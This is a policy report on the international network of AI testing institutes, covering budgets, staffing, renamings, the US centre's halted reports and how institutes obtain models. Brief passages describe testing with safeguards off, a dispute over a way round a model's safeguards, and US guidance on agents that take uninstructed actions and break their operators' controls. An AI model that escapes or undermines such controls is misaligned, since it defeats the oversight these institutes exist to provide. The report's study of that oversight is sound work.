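Britain and Canada gave further evidence of this preference on 13 October 2026, when they renewed a partnership that they had first announced in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes three areas of work:

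- Standards: develop compatible standards for AI security and identify priorities for international ones.
- Information: improve arrangements for sharing it, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, and exchange lessons on resilience.
- Technical work: hold regular exchanges on the abilities of leading models, new risks and evaluation methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

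Much of this also falls within the network's remit, yet the announcement does not mention the network, even though Britain coordinated it at the time. The two governments may have left it out because the text was short and about their own relationship. But they would have had less reason to set up regular exchanges of their own if the network already gave them what they wanted on evaluation methods.

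The reference to Five Eyes is more important. Only four of the network's ten members belong to this intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Adan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchanged intelligence. The UK and Canada now seem to be taking roughly that approach. The alliance had already issued a joint call in June 2026 for organisations to act on the growing cyber risk from AI.

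However, the partnership is not much firmer than the network. The two governments promise only to "explore" coordinated evaluations, whereas the network has run three joint tests. Secrecy is easier in a small group, but its members may still not do the work.

### What the network adds

A network has a practical advantage over bilateral agreements. Connecting every pair of ten members would take 45 agreements, which might contain 45 slightly different sets of methods. Holding one meeting and writing one document takes much less work. The network mainly needs staff time and travel from its members, so even modest benefits could justify it.

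The network can also do some things that two institutes working together would find difficult. For instance, the joint tests showed which languages AI judges were least reliable in. Britain and Canada could have paid translators to help them find this out, but they would have had less reason to investigate it.

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the network "one of the most tangible policy innovations of the AI Summit Series". That judgement is reasonable, since the summits have mostly produced declarations.

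Finlay praises the network as an institution, but gives no examples of anyone using its results. In the same article she writes that policymakers are making important decisions without enough verified measurements, evaluations and technical standards, which she compares to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. If she is right, the network had not yet met the main need it was supposed to serve. She proposes strengthening the institutes and linking their work to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which would at least give the network a definite audience.

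Members that cannot test leading models themselves have the most to gain. Adan and colleagues pointed out that if institutes shared results, all of them could be well informed even when only a few had access. This would clearly benefit a country like Kenya, which is outside Five Eyes and has much less bargaining power with developers than Britain or the United States. The benefit would also be fairly easy to recognise, because a government would change its advice or safeguards in response to another member's findings about a model its own institute could not test. No member has publicly reported such a case.

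## Budgets and staff compared with the developers

A member's ability to test models for itself depends partly on its budget. The British institute has about eight times the annual funding of the American one, and together they have around $90 million a year. A large developer can outspend them many times over. But testing a model costs far less than building one, so the gap in spending is only weak evidence that governments cannot do the testing. Shortages of specialist staff and of time to spend on each model are probably the bigger problem.

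### What the members spend

| Member | Latest annual funding | What the figure covers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60 million (2026/27) | Planned research and development budget, before the extra money announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff (2025/26); total not established |
| United States | $10 million (fiscal year 2026) | The most that Congress set aside for the centre within NIST's AI budget | Not established |
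| Australia, Canada, European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | Not established | – | Not established |

Some of the members whose figure is listed as "Not established" may well publish it. The yearly sums that Australia and South Korea pledged at the network's launch were for research on synthetic content, not for running an institute, so they can't be used as budget figures here.

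The two figures reported for the British institute's budget, £66 million a year and £240 million, are both correct but cover different periods. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned to give the institute £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million, 9% less, in each of the next four years. The £240 million, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported as part of the ministry's settlement, is the total for those four years. The ministry describes the money as enough to maintain current operations, but inflation will reduce what it buys. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy only what £56.5 million bought in 2026/27. The budget figures are plans for research and development spending, and the ministry warns that actual spending may differ.

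The government has since changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, and the Budget of 28 October included it, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). The annual increase depends on how the government spreads the money. If spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, for example, it would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year. Britain can easily afford this. The institute had the smallest of the nine budgets in the ministry's 2025 plans, at less than half the planned spending on the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's standards for physical measurements.

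The American figure is less certain. The statement accompanying the spending law for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, directs at least $55 million to NIST's research on AI and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that to the US centre, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. But *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials in June, put the centre's funding at $11 million without explaining the difference. NIST may be counting money from another part of its budget. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

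The administration has asked Congress for $28 million for the centre in fiscal year 2027, while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. The House of Representatives' version of the budget had a similar total for the laboratories, which does not show the centre's share. Even $28 million would be about a third of the British institute's £60 million. The extra money would be mainly for national purposes. Gates and Szakal list testing commercial systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, analysing leading Chinese models, and promoting American AI abroad, but they do not mention the network.

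Congress may make the centre's future more secure. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre would still need an appropriation every year, because authorising money does not provide it.

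Staffing differs as much as funding. The British institute has grown to over 100 technical staff, according to its ministry's latest annual report, published in July (DSIT, 2026). The American centre has lost staff and has no permanent director. The government dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre, ABC News reports. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so it seems to think the centre is too small.

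### The spending ratio

To add the two budgets together, one needs an exchange rate. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave the additional £120 million as $161 million in October 2026, which makes a pound worth about $1.34. The sum is then:

- United Kingdom: £60 million × 161 ÷ 120 = $80.5 million
- United States: $10 million
- Total: $90.5 million a year

Britain provides 89% of this total. Each $1 billion that a developer spends in a year is about 11 times the two institutes' combined budget, so a hypothetical developer spending $10 billion would outspend them by about 110 to 1.

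Including the missing budgets would lower the ratio but still leave a large gap. If each of the other eight members had as much money as Britain, which is surely an overestimate, the network's members would together spend about $735 million (nine times $80.5 million, plus the American $10 million). The $10 billion developer would still outspend them by 14 to 1. Counting all $55 million of NIST's AI research instead of the centre's $10 million would change the ratio even less.

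One recent gift gives a sense of the companies' resources. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models to a single laboratory, Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, according to HM Treasury. That is more than three times the British institute's planned budget for 2026/27, although the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value and the lab may use them over several years.

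A developer's total spending is a poor measure of what an institute needs, because much of it pays for training models and running them for customers, which an institute does not have to do. The developer's budget for testing its own models would be a fairer comparison. An institute might need to match that budget to repeat all of the developer's tests, but it could spend less if it chose a few important ones and checked them well.

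### What a test costs

The cost of running a test is roughly the number of tasks, times the number of attempts at each, times the price of an attempt. The network's test of AI agents, for example, made one attempt at each of 156 tasks in nine languages with two models, for a total of 2,808 attempts. Making ten attempts at each task would have given more reliable results but required 28,080 attempts.

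This hardly matters with simple questions, because each answer costs very little. Agents cost more, especially on long tasks, because they usually reread the record of what they have done so far every time they act. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), an agent reads 55,000 tokens in a 10-step task and about 5 million, or roughly 90 times as many, in a 100-step task. Developers can reduce the cost by storing and reusing some of this work, but long tasks still cost much more than short ones.

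How much such a test strains an institute depends on its budget. If each attempt at a long task cost $100, the 28,080 attempts would cost $2.8 million, which is 3.5% of the British institute's annual budget but 28% of the American centre's. The British institute could afford several such tests a year, while the American centre would have to give up much of its other work to pay for two. The $100 price is an assumption, and a developer may provide free access. The institute would then depend on the company it was testing for the size of the test as well as for the model.

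People must also read some of what the agents did, because the joint tests found that AI judges were often too lenient. At ten minutes each, checking all 2,808 attempts would take one person 468 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Checking a sample would take less time, but even if computing became cheaper, the work would still need people who can recognize a dangerous answer.

### Staff, releases and secure computing

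Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the British institute's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. For example, they advise the institute not to become a research funder or take charge of introducing AI into public services. The additional £120 million could stretch staff further if ministers expect new programmes in return.

Companies can pay more than the institutes, which makes hiring harder. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI website, describes competition with well-funded companies for engineers and scientists as a challenge for institutes. The British institute opened an office in San Francisco to be near such people, and had already hired top researchers from large AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has recruited well despite its lower salaries. Lower pay has therefore not prevented Britain from building a strong team, though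 it may have made the team smaller or led some people to leave sooner.

A bigger budget would not necessarily solve the problem of low pay. The British institute's budget of £66 million for 2025/26 is equivalent to up to £660,000 for each of its technical staff. Most of this presumably goes on costs such as computing, research grants and support staff, but the size of the budget is probably not what keeps salaries down. If civil service pay rules are the cause, the government would have to relax them before more money could help.

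By the time of the ministry's annual report, the British institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, or slightly more than one a month between its launch in November 2023 and the end of March 2026. If its 100 or so technical staff had done nothing else, they could have spent about eight years of combined working time on each model, at a cost of about £5 million. The real figures must be lower, because the staff also do research and build software. At this average pace, the institute looks large enough to test most important releases in some depth.

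The average is less reassuring when several developers release models in the same month. Each may offer access for only a short time, and all will need the same few specialists in cyberattacks or biological weapons. An institute cannot save unused staff time from a quiet month for a busy one. It can hire more people than it normally needs, prepare automated tests in advance so that its specialists can focus on surprising results, or test fewer models. Money helps with the first two, but training a specialist or building a good test takes longer than the few weeks before a release.

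How much an institute spends on secure computing depends on how it tests models. If the developer runs the model and the institute sends it questions over the internet, the institute needs little hardware. More thorough tests may require access to the model's internal workings. To run a leading model itself, an institute would need powerful computers and good protection against theft. *AI Safety Institutes* also points out that some national security tests may be open only to government bodies cleared to handle sensitive information. An institute without that clearance cannot do these tests even if it has the money.

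The British institute's own budget may understate its computing power. The ministry's 2025 settlement separately included a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, a public pool of computers for AI research. Any access the institute has to these computers gives it an advantage over members whose governments have no such pool. Members could share computers, and the partnership Britain and Canada formed in 2024 covered computing resources as well as research. But the owner would still decide how much to share and who could use them first.

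### Unequal members

Only two budgets are established, so the exact inequality in funding among the network's members is unknown, but it is plainly large. Even the United States, home to several of the leading developers, funds its centre at an eighth of the British level. *AI Safety Institutes* warned in 2024 that many countries lacked the money and expertise to evaluate the latest systems. France's paper on how evaluators should set priorities when resources are short suggests that members face this problem too.

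In joint work, a member with more staff and better tools tends to make more of the decisions. Singapore, for example, had much more control over the multilingual test than Kenya did. If a small institute has two or three people available, joining an exercise someone else designed may be sensible, but they will have little opportunity to question the design. A larger institute can also spare people to attend meetings and draft documents, which gives it considerable influence in a body without its own staff.

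Influence depends on more than money, though. The American centre has shaped the network's written guidance with a small fraction of the British institute's budget, partly because it could draw on a much larger agency with long experience of setting standards. A small member might have similar influence on a narrower subject if it produced the best work in that area.

This makes it attractive to divide the work by region or subject, which *AI Safety Institutes* suggested as a future step. Dividing it by language already works well. In the test of agents, one language made up 312 of the 2,808 attempts. At ten minutes each, one person could check these in 52 hours, while the whole exercise would take 468. A small institute can manage that, and its staff may notice mistakes in Telugu or Kiswahili that a much richer institute would miss.

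But dividing the work does not answer the criticism that governments are too small to keep up. The spending ratios above are already calculated as if members pooled their budgets and duplicated no work. Members actually duplicate some work and spend much of their money on national priorities, so much less is available for joint testing. Even a perfect division of labour would only bring the network up to those ratios.

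It is also harder to divide the work on the most dangerous capabilities. Every member can contribute to work on languages, but few are likely to have specialists in biological weapons, the legal authority to handle secret information and early access to models. The same one or two institutes would probably run these tests every time. The others would save money but have to trust results they could not check, and the network's current rules would not even require anyone to show them the results. A second institute able to repeat some of the tests might be the only way for members to discover a serious mistake, even though it would look like wasteful duplication in a budget.

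Specialisation would also make the network more vulnerable to one government's decisions. If Britain did most of the work on cybersecurity and then cut its institute's budget, other members could not quickly replace its staff. *AI Safety Institutes* recommends lending experts to smaller institutes and sharing technical tools, both of which would reduce this risk. Britain has already helped some other countries set up their institutes, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and its free Inspect software saves them the cost of building their own. Lending experts is harder, because the British institute would give up some of the people it most needs when a new model arrives.

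## The renamings of 2025 and changes of government

The governments that fund the institutes also decide their purpose. In 2025 Britain and the United States each removed the word "safety" from their institute's name, and the network did the same in December. Most of the technical work continued under the new names. The American centre faced a more serious change in 2026, when White House officials, without changing its name or remit, reportedly told it to stop publishing its reviews of models.

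### Britain: from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Conservatives had founded the institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election.

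The science ministry announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The loss was probably small. The institute's original plans included the effects of AI on society, but it was best known for testing dangerous capabilities. It gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence and security agencies. It continued to test leading models, and Kyle said that its work would not change.

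The timing suggests that Britain may also have been considering the US government's views. Three days earlier, at the Paris summit, Vice-President JD Vance had dismissed what he saw as excessive worry about AI safety, and Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's declaration. However, Kyle gave no such reason, and "security" was also easier to defend in a tight budget.

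The institute's later record supports Kyle's claim of continuity. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. The institute has also moved closer to the security services. Its interim director from September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

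### The United States: from safety to standards and innovation

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI within a week. The US AI Safety Institute had been created because of that order, but it survived the repeal. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute, however, had no power to censor or regulate anyone.

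The centre's tasks no longer included the broad aim of making AI transparent, robust and reliable. The centre would instead concentrate on what the department called "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Lutnick kept the centre inside NIST, where it would continue to help industry write voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks.

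The additions mostly concerned foreign countries. The centre was to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, including any hidden backdoors, and to follow the international competition in AI. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* notes that it was also to represent the United States in international discussions. NIST says this job includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre may therefore have to oppose the rules of the EU AI Office, a fellow member of the network.

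By March 2026 the commercial purpose was even clearer. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Of these, only secure deployment could clearly include work on harm that American models might cause.

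The centre's second renaming changed only the wording. In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and by mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that the order applies the new term to the same technologies that federal law already defines as AI. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

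### The network: from safety to measurement

The network's members confirmed their new name at the San Diego meeting in December 2025. The UK government said the name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and would help the science of measurement keep pace with the technology. Neither the British statement nor MLex's summary of it, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), attributed the change to American pressure. But by then the network's first chair and its new coordinator no longer had "safety" in their own names.

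The table compares the members' 2024 mission statement with the British announcement of December 2025, and both with what the network did afterwards.

| Topic | Mission statement, 2024 | Announcement, 2025 | Work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Risks and capabilities of advanced AI | Measuring capabilities; no mention of risks | Papers on how to evaluate |
| Testing | Common practices, perhaps joint exercises | Rigorous, practical ways of testing; no mention of joint exercises | No new joint test announced |
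| Guidance | Shared approaches, including to interpreting results | Help for countries to "align on best practices" | First joint guidance, which excludes interpretation |
| Inclusion | Information and tools for countries in all regions | Support for "partners" | Guidance suitable for new evaluators |
| Wider benefit | Safety of advanced AI | Public trust, adoption and jobs | Methods that serve either aim |

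The vocabulary changed considerably. In the 2025 announcement, the word "safety" appears only in the network's old name, and "risk" does not appear. The UK government instead presented evaluation as a way to build public trust, so that people adopt AI and businesses grow.

The work changed less, and some of that change came before the new name. The network published its last joint test in July 2025, five months before the renaming, and the institutes that ran it were already more interested in learning how to test agents than in the scores. The guidance published in 2026 would also have fitted the 2024 mission statement. The new name therefore described the members' existing work more accurately than the old one did.

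The comparison is limited because a short press release leaves out much that a founding document includes. The UK government did not announce that the members had withdrawn their mission statement, so they may still regard its four areas of work as valid.

The institutes' names are a poor guide to their work. A safety institute, a security institute and a centre for standards and innovation all now test whether models can help with cyberattacks. Japan's institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), still has "safety" in its name. On 30 October 2026 it published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing code for attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The American centre had tested an earlier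 model in the same series in July, for much the same reason.

### The American centre in 2026

In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that hostility to his former employer, Anthropic, was part of the reason. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre test their models before release. The department deleted the announcement within a week, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), carried by ARY News.

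#### The renamed consortium

On 29 May NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. NIST had set up this group of companies, universities and other organisations in 2024 to advise on measuring AI safety. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces the change to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025, which recommended using the consortium to develop measurements that would promote AI. The new scope includes spreading the use of American AI, and existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope.

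Much of the old subject matter survived. MeriTalk lists six task groups, including ones on chemical and biological security, AI risks, and bias. Britain had told its own institute not to focus on bias. It is hard to say whether these groups continue earlier projects, because FedScoop found that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements since its foundation.

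#### The June order and the halt to public reports

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asked developers to voluntarily let the government test their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order required officials to create a framework for this testing, and its stated purpose was to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

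The order seems to have weakened the centre, which already tested models before their release. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. The Journal's report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House memo on national security from about the same time also gave security officials a role in dealing with AI threats but did not mention the centre.

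Officials had a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because models such as Mythos can carry out cyberattacks and a detailed report on one could help attackers as well as defenders. But a blanket halt to publication would also withhold findings without that risk, such as a model's overall score or how often it refuses dangerous requests. The order, as reported, did not require secrecy. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role, which suggests that at least one large developer preferred a civilian tester to the security agencies.

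#### Whether the halt still applies

The centre resumed some publishing within six weeks. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The centre judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and roughly level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. It also found the model less likely than American models to block sensitive biological questions. Six days later the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

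On 16 October the centre also issued safety guidance with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, listing ten practices for dealing with AI agents that escape their operators' control. Yet in November an Associated Press story, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, said the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped.

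These facts are consistent if the restriction now mainly concerns American models. Both July reports were about Chinese open-weight models and served the centre's task of tracking foreign competitors. The October guidance covered how to handle incidents and did not assess a particular model. The centre does not appear to have published an assessment of a new American model since June, although Transformer's sources say it continues to test them.

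No official seems to have announced that the instruction has ended. Its original justification has weakened, because the White House had finished its testing framework by early August, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. But the White House had not published the framework or said when companies would start using it, so officials could still argue that they were implementing the order.

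#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence*, 2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes it as a task force with 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. Its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff.

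The centre's relationship to this body is unclear. Formally, it remains part of NIST and keeps the remit it received in 2025, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff have recently been answering informally to a White House office, which the news agency did not name. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House replied with a general statement about the Force.

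The arrangement might bring the centre more money and attention, as some people told the Associated Press. It also makes the centre's findings easier to suppress. If its staff conclude that an important American model is dangerous, they may first have to tell an office whose priorities include American dominance in AI. The Force may settle the matter in its report, which is due in early February 2027 if the 120 days began with Trump's announcement.

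### Survival or loss of purpose

The network's narrower remit may have kept the United States in it. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the administration would "continue to push back against global AI governance" at the UN, the G7 and elsewhere, according to Lima-Strong (2026) in *Transcript*. But the American centre had hosted the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST published the results in February 2026. The administration was evidently willing to work with other countries on methods for measuring AI, even though it opposed international rules.

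American participation also grew as the network turned to methods. The United States was not listed as a participant in either of the larger joint tests in 2025, but it strongly influenced the written guidance of 2026. The network's new name may have contributed to this change, but the timing does not show that it did. The second test was published six weeks after Lutnick removed "safety" from his own centre's name, and the Americans still did not take part. They also had a reason to stay in the network whatever it was called, because the centre's remit includes making American standards dominant abroad.

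A critic could reply that the network survived by giving up its purpose. Measurement improves safety only if somebody decides which results are dangerous and what to do about them. The network's guidance does not cover either decision, and its members have not agreed on shared risk thresholds or a joint response to incidents.

The members had done none of these things in the 13 months when the network still had "safety" in its name, so the renaming cannot have stopped them. At most, it made the omissions easier to defend, because a government that wants the network to discuss dangerous results can no longer appeal to its name and has to rely on a mission statement that members seldom mention.

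The American guidance of October 2026 also suggests that members can work on safety without using the word "safety". It introduces the term "SI control incident" for a case in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break the operator's controls. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cyberattack. Operators should expect agents to find weaknesses in their controls and should be able to shut them down quickly. People worried about AI safety had been making these points for years when the American government accepted them, a few weeks after it gave up the term "artificial intelligence".

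The evidence therefore suggests that the technical remit helped the network survive, with only modest harm to its work. Secrecy threatens the network's purpose more than the new name does. An American centre that cannot publish its findings on American models can still help write a guide to elicitation, but it is unlikely to warn nine other governments about a model that the White House does not want discussed.

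### Which institutes a minister could close

A government can abolish some institutes much more easily than others.

| Member | Legal footing | What closing it would probably take |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Commission decision of January 2024; duties under the AI Act | A Commission decision for the office itself, but a change in the law to end the duties |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, permits the science minister to run an institute | A ministerial decision, since the law permits an institute but does not seem to require one |
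| Japan | Part of IPA, an agency with its own founding law | A government decision that leaves the agency in place |
| France | Joint programme of existing public bodies | A government decision |
| United Kingdom | Part of the science ministry, with no law of its own | A ministerial decision |
| United States | Part of NIST, with no law of its own | A decision by the commerce secretary, unless Congress objects |
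| Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore | Not established | Not established |

The EU AI Office has the most secure position because somebody must enforce the AI Act even if the Commission reorganises its departments. The British and American institutes, which do the most testing of leading models, are among the easiest to close. Kyle said in November 2024 that he would turn the British institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it some distance from ministers, but in 2026 it was still part of the ministry. It depends on political support for its protection. Ministers of both main parties have supported it, and the government has just promised it more money.

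Congress could give the American centre a firmer basis through Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously. The bill would provide $20 million a year, twice the centre's funding in fiscal year 2026. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because he could not yet specify its needs exactly, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios told the committee in July that he too thought the centre would benefit from more resources.

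But the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, so Obernolte's party, the Republicans, will lose control of the agenda. This may not hurt the bill much, because the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million, and her party has promised more oversight of AI companies and of the administration.

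Even if the bill passes, merely establishing the centre in law would not prevent a repeat of 2026, when the White House dismissed a director and reportedly stopped the centre's public reports without abolishing it. To protect the centre's work, Congress would also have to require publication of its findings and limit the grounds on which officials can withhold them.

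## How institutes obtain models to test

To test an unreleased model, an institute needs either the developer's consent or a legal power to demand access. The European Commission is the only member of the network with such a power, which it has held since 2 August 2026. It has used the power to ask developers questions, but does not appear to have used it to obtain a model. The British and American institutes, which have tested far more unreleased models, rely on voluntary agreements.

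### A voluntary test, step by step

Before testing a model, an institute makes an agreement with the developer. The American centre's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are memoranda of understanding, which set out what each side intends to do. A developer can decline to sign one, or stop cooperating later without breaking a law.

The developer then has to offer a model. An institute cannot ask for a model it does not know exists, so the developer largely decides which versions the institute tests and when. For example, the British institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Anthropic's original Mythos model but did not receive Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

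Access can take several forms:

- Public interface: the institute sends prompts and reads the answers, as a customer would. This is a fair test of the safeguards, but a refusal may hide what the model could do without them.
- Safeguards off: the model answers requests that the public version would refuse. The institute can then measure what an attacker would gain by getting round the safeguards.
- Weights: the developer hands over the numbers that the model learned in training. The institute can run the model on its own computers, study its internal workings and train it further.
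- Embedded access: evaluators work with the developer for an extended period, with much the same access to models, documents and staff as an employee.

A developer can refuse any of these or offer a weaker form. American developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST does not mention model weights.

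The developer also controls the time available, because it knows the release date and can change it. Trump's June 2026 order asks for up to 30 days before wider release. In that time, three people working full-time could check all 2,808 attempts in the network's test of AI agents, at ten minutes each, but only if the model arrives on the first day and no attempt needs checking twice. If the developer keeps training the model during the test, some of the results may not apply to the version it releases.

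The developer and the institute both see the results, and other parts of the government may too. In the United States, evaluators from across government can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from different agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which is useful when the test questions contain secrets about weapons. Other members of the network have no right to any of this information.

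Whether test results are published depends on the institute's agreement with the developer and on the government. Developers have reported some of the British institute's findings in their own system cards. The American centre's public reports on American models appear to have stopped in June 2026 because of the White House.

If a test finds a problem, the institute can tell the developer and recommend a fix. NIST says its agreements support "voluntary product improvements", among other things. Neither the British nor the American institute can stop a release, so the developer can repair the model, delay it, limit who may use it or release it anyway.

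The US government has other powers, however. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the commerce secretary ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company cut off every customer to avoid breaching it. The dispute was partly about a possible way round the model's safeguards. The White House later eased the restrictions. The order used export control law and had nothing to do with the centre's testing agreements, but a developer deciding whether to cooperate with the centre would presumably remember it.

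### The American agreements of 2026

The US centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and testing before and after release. With these, all the major American developers had agreed to voluntary testing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out.

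The centre also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Neither NIST nor Axios explains which terms changed. In its announcement, NIST also does not say how early developers must provide a model or whether they can object to publication.

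By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. This is a respectable number for a body with about $10 million a year. But it is unclear how many of the evaluations took place before release, and the centre may have evaluated some models more than once. The total is therefore not directly comparable with the British institute's count of more than 30 models.

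It is also debatable how voluntary the agreements are. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement while in a legal dispute with the same government. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk because it refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. RUSI argues that a company in this position has little leverage to refuse access. Developers may also give the government early access because a good relationship could help them win contracts.

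The June order states that it does not authorize licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so outsiders cannot check whether a developer has submitted every model it should have.

### The Commission's legal power

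The EU's AI Act gives the Commission three main powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information, under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, and under Article 93 it can request corrective measures. The AI Office exercises these powers for the Commission.

To evaluate a model, the European Commission can request access to it through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, according to the Commission's *Article 92*. A regulation setting out the detailed procedures entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft regulation went beyond the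 examples in the Act by listing model weights and access to the computers that host a model among the forms of access the Commission could specify.

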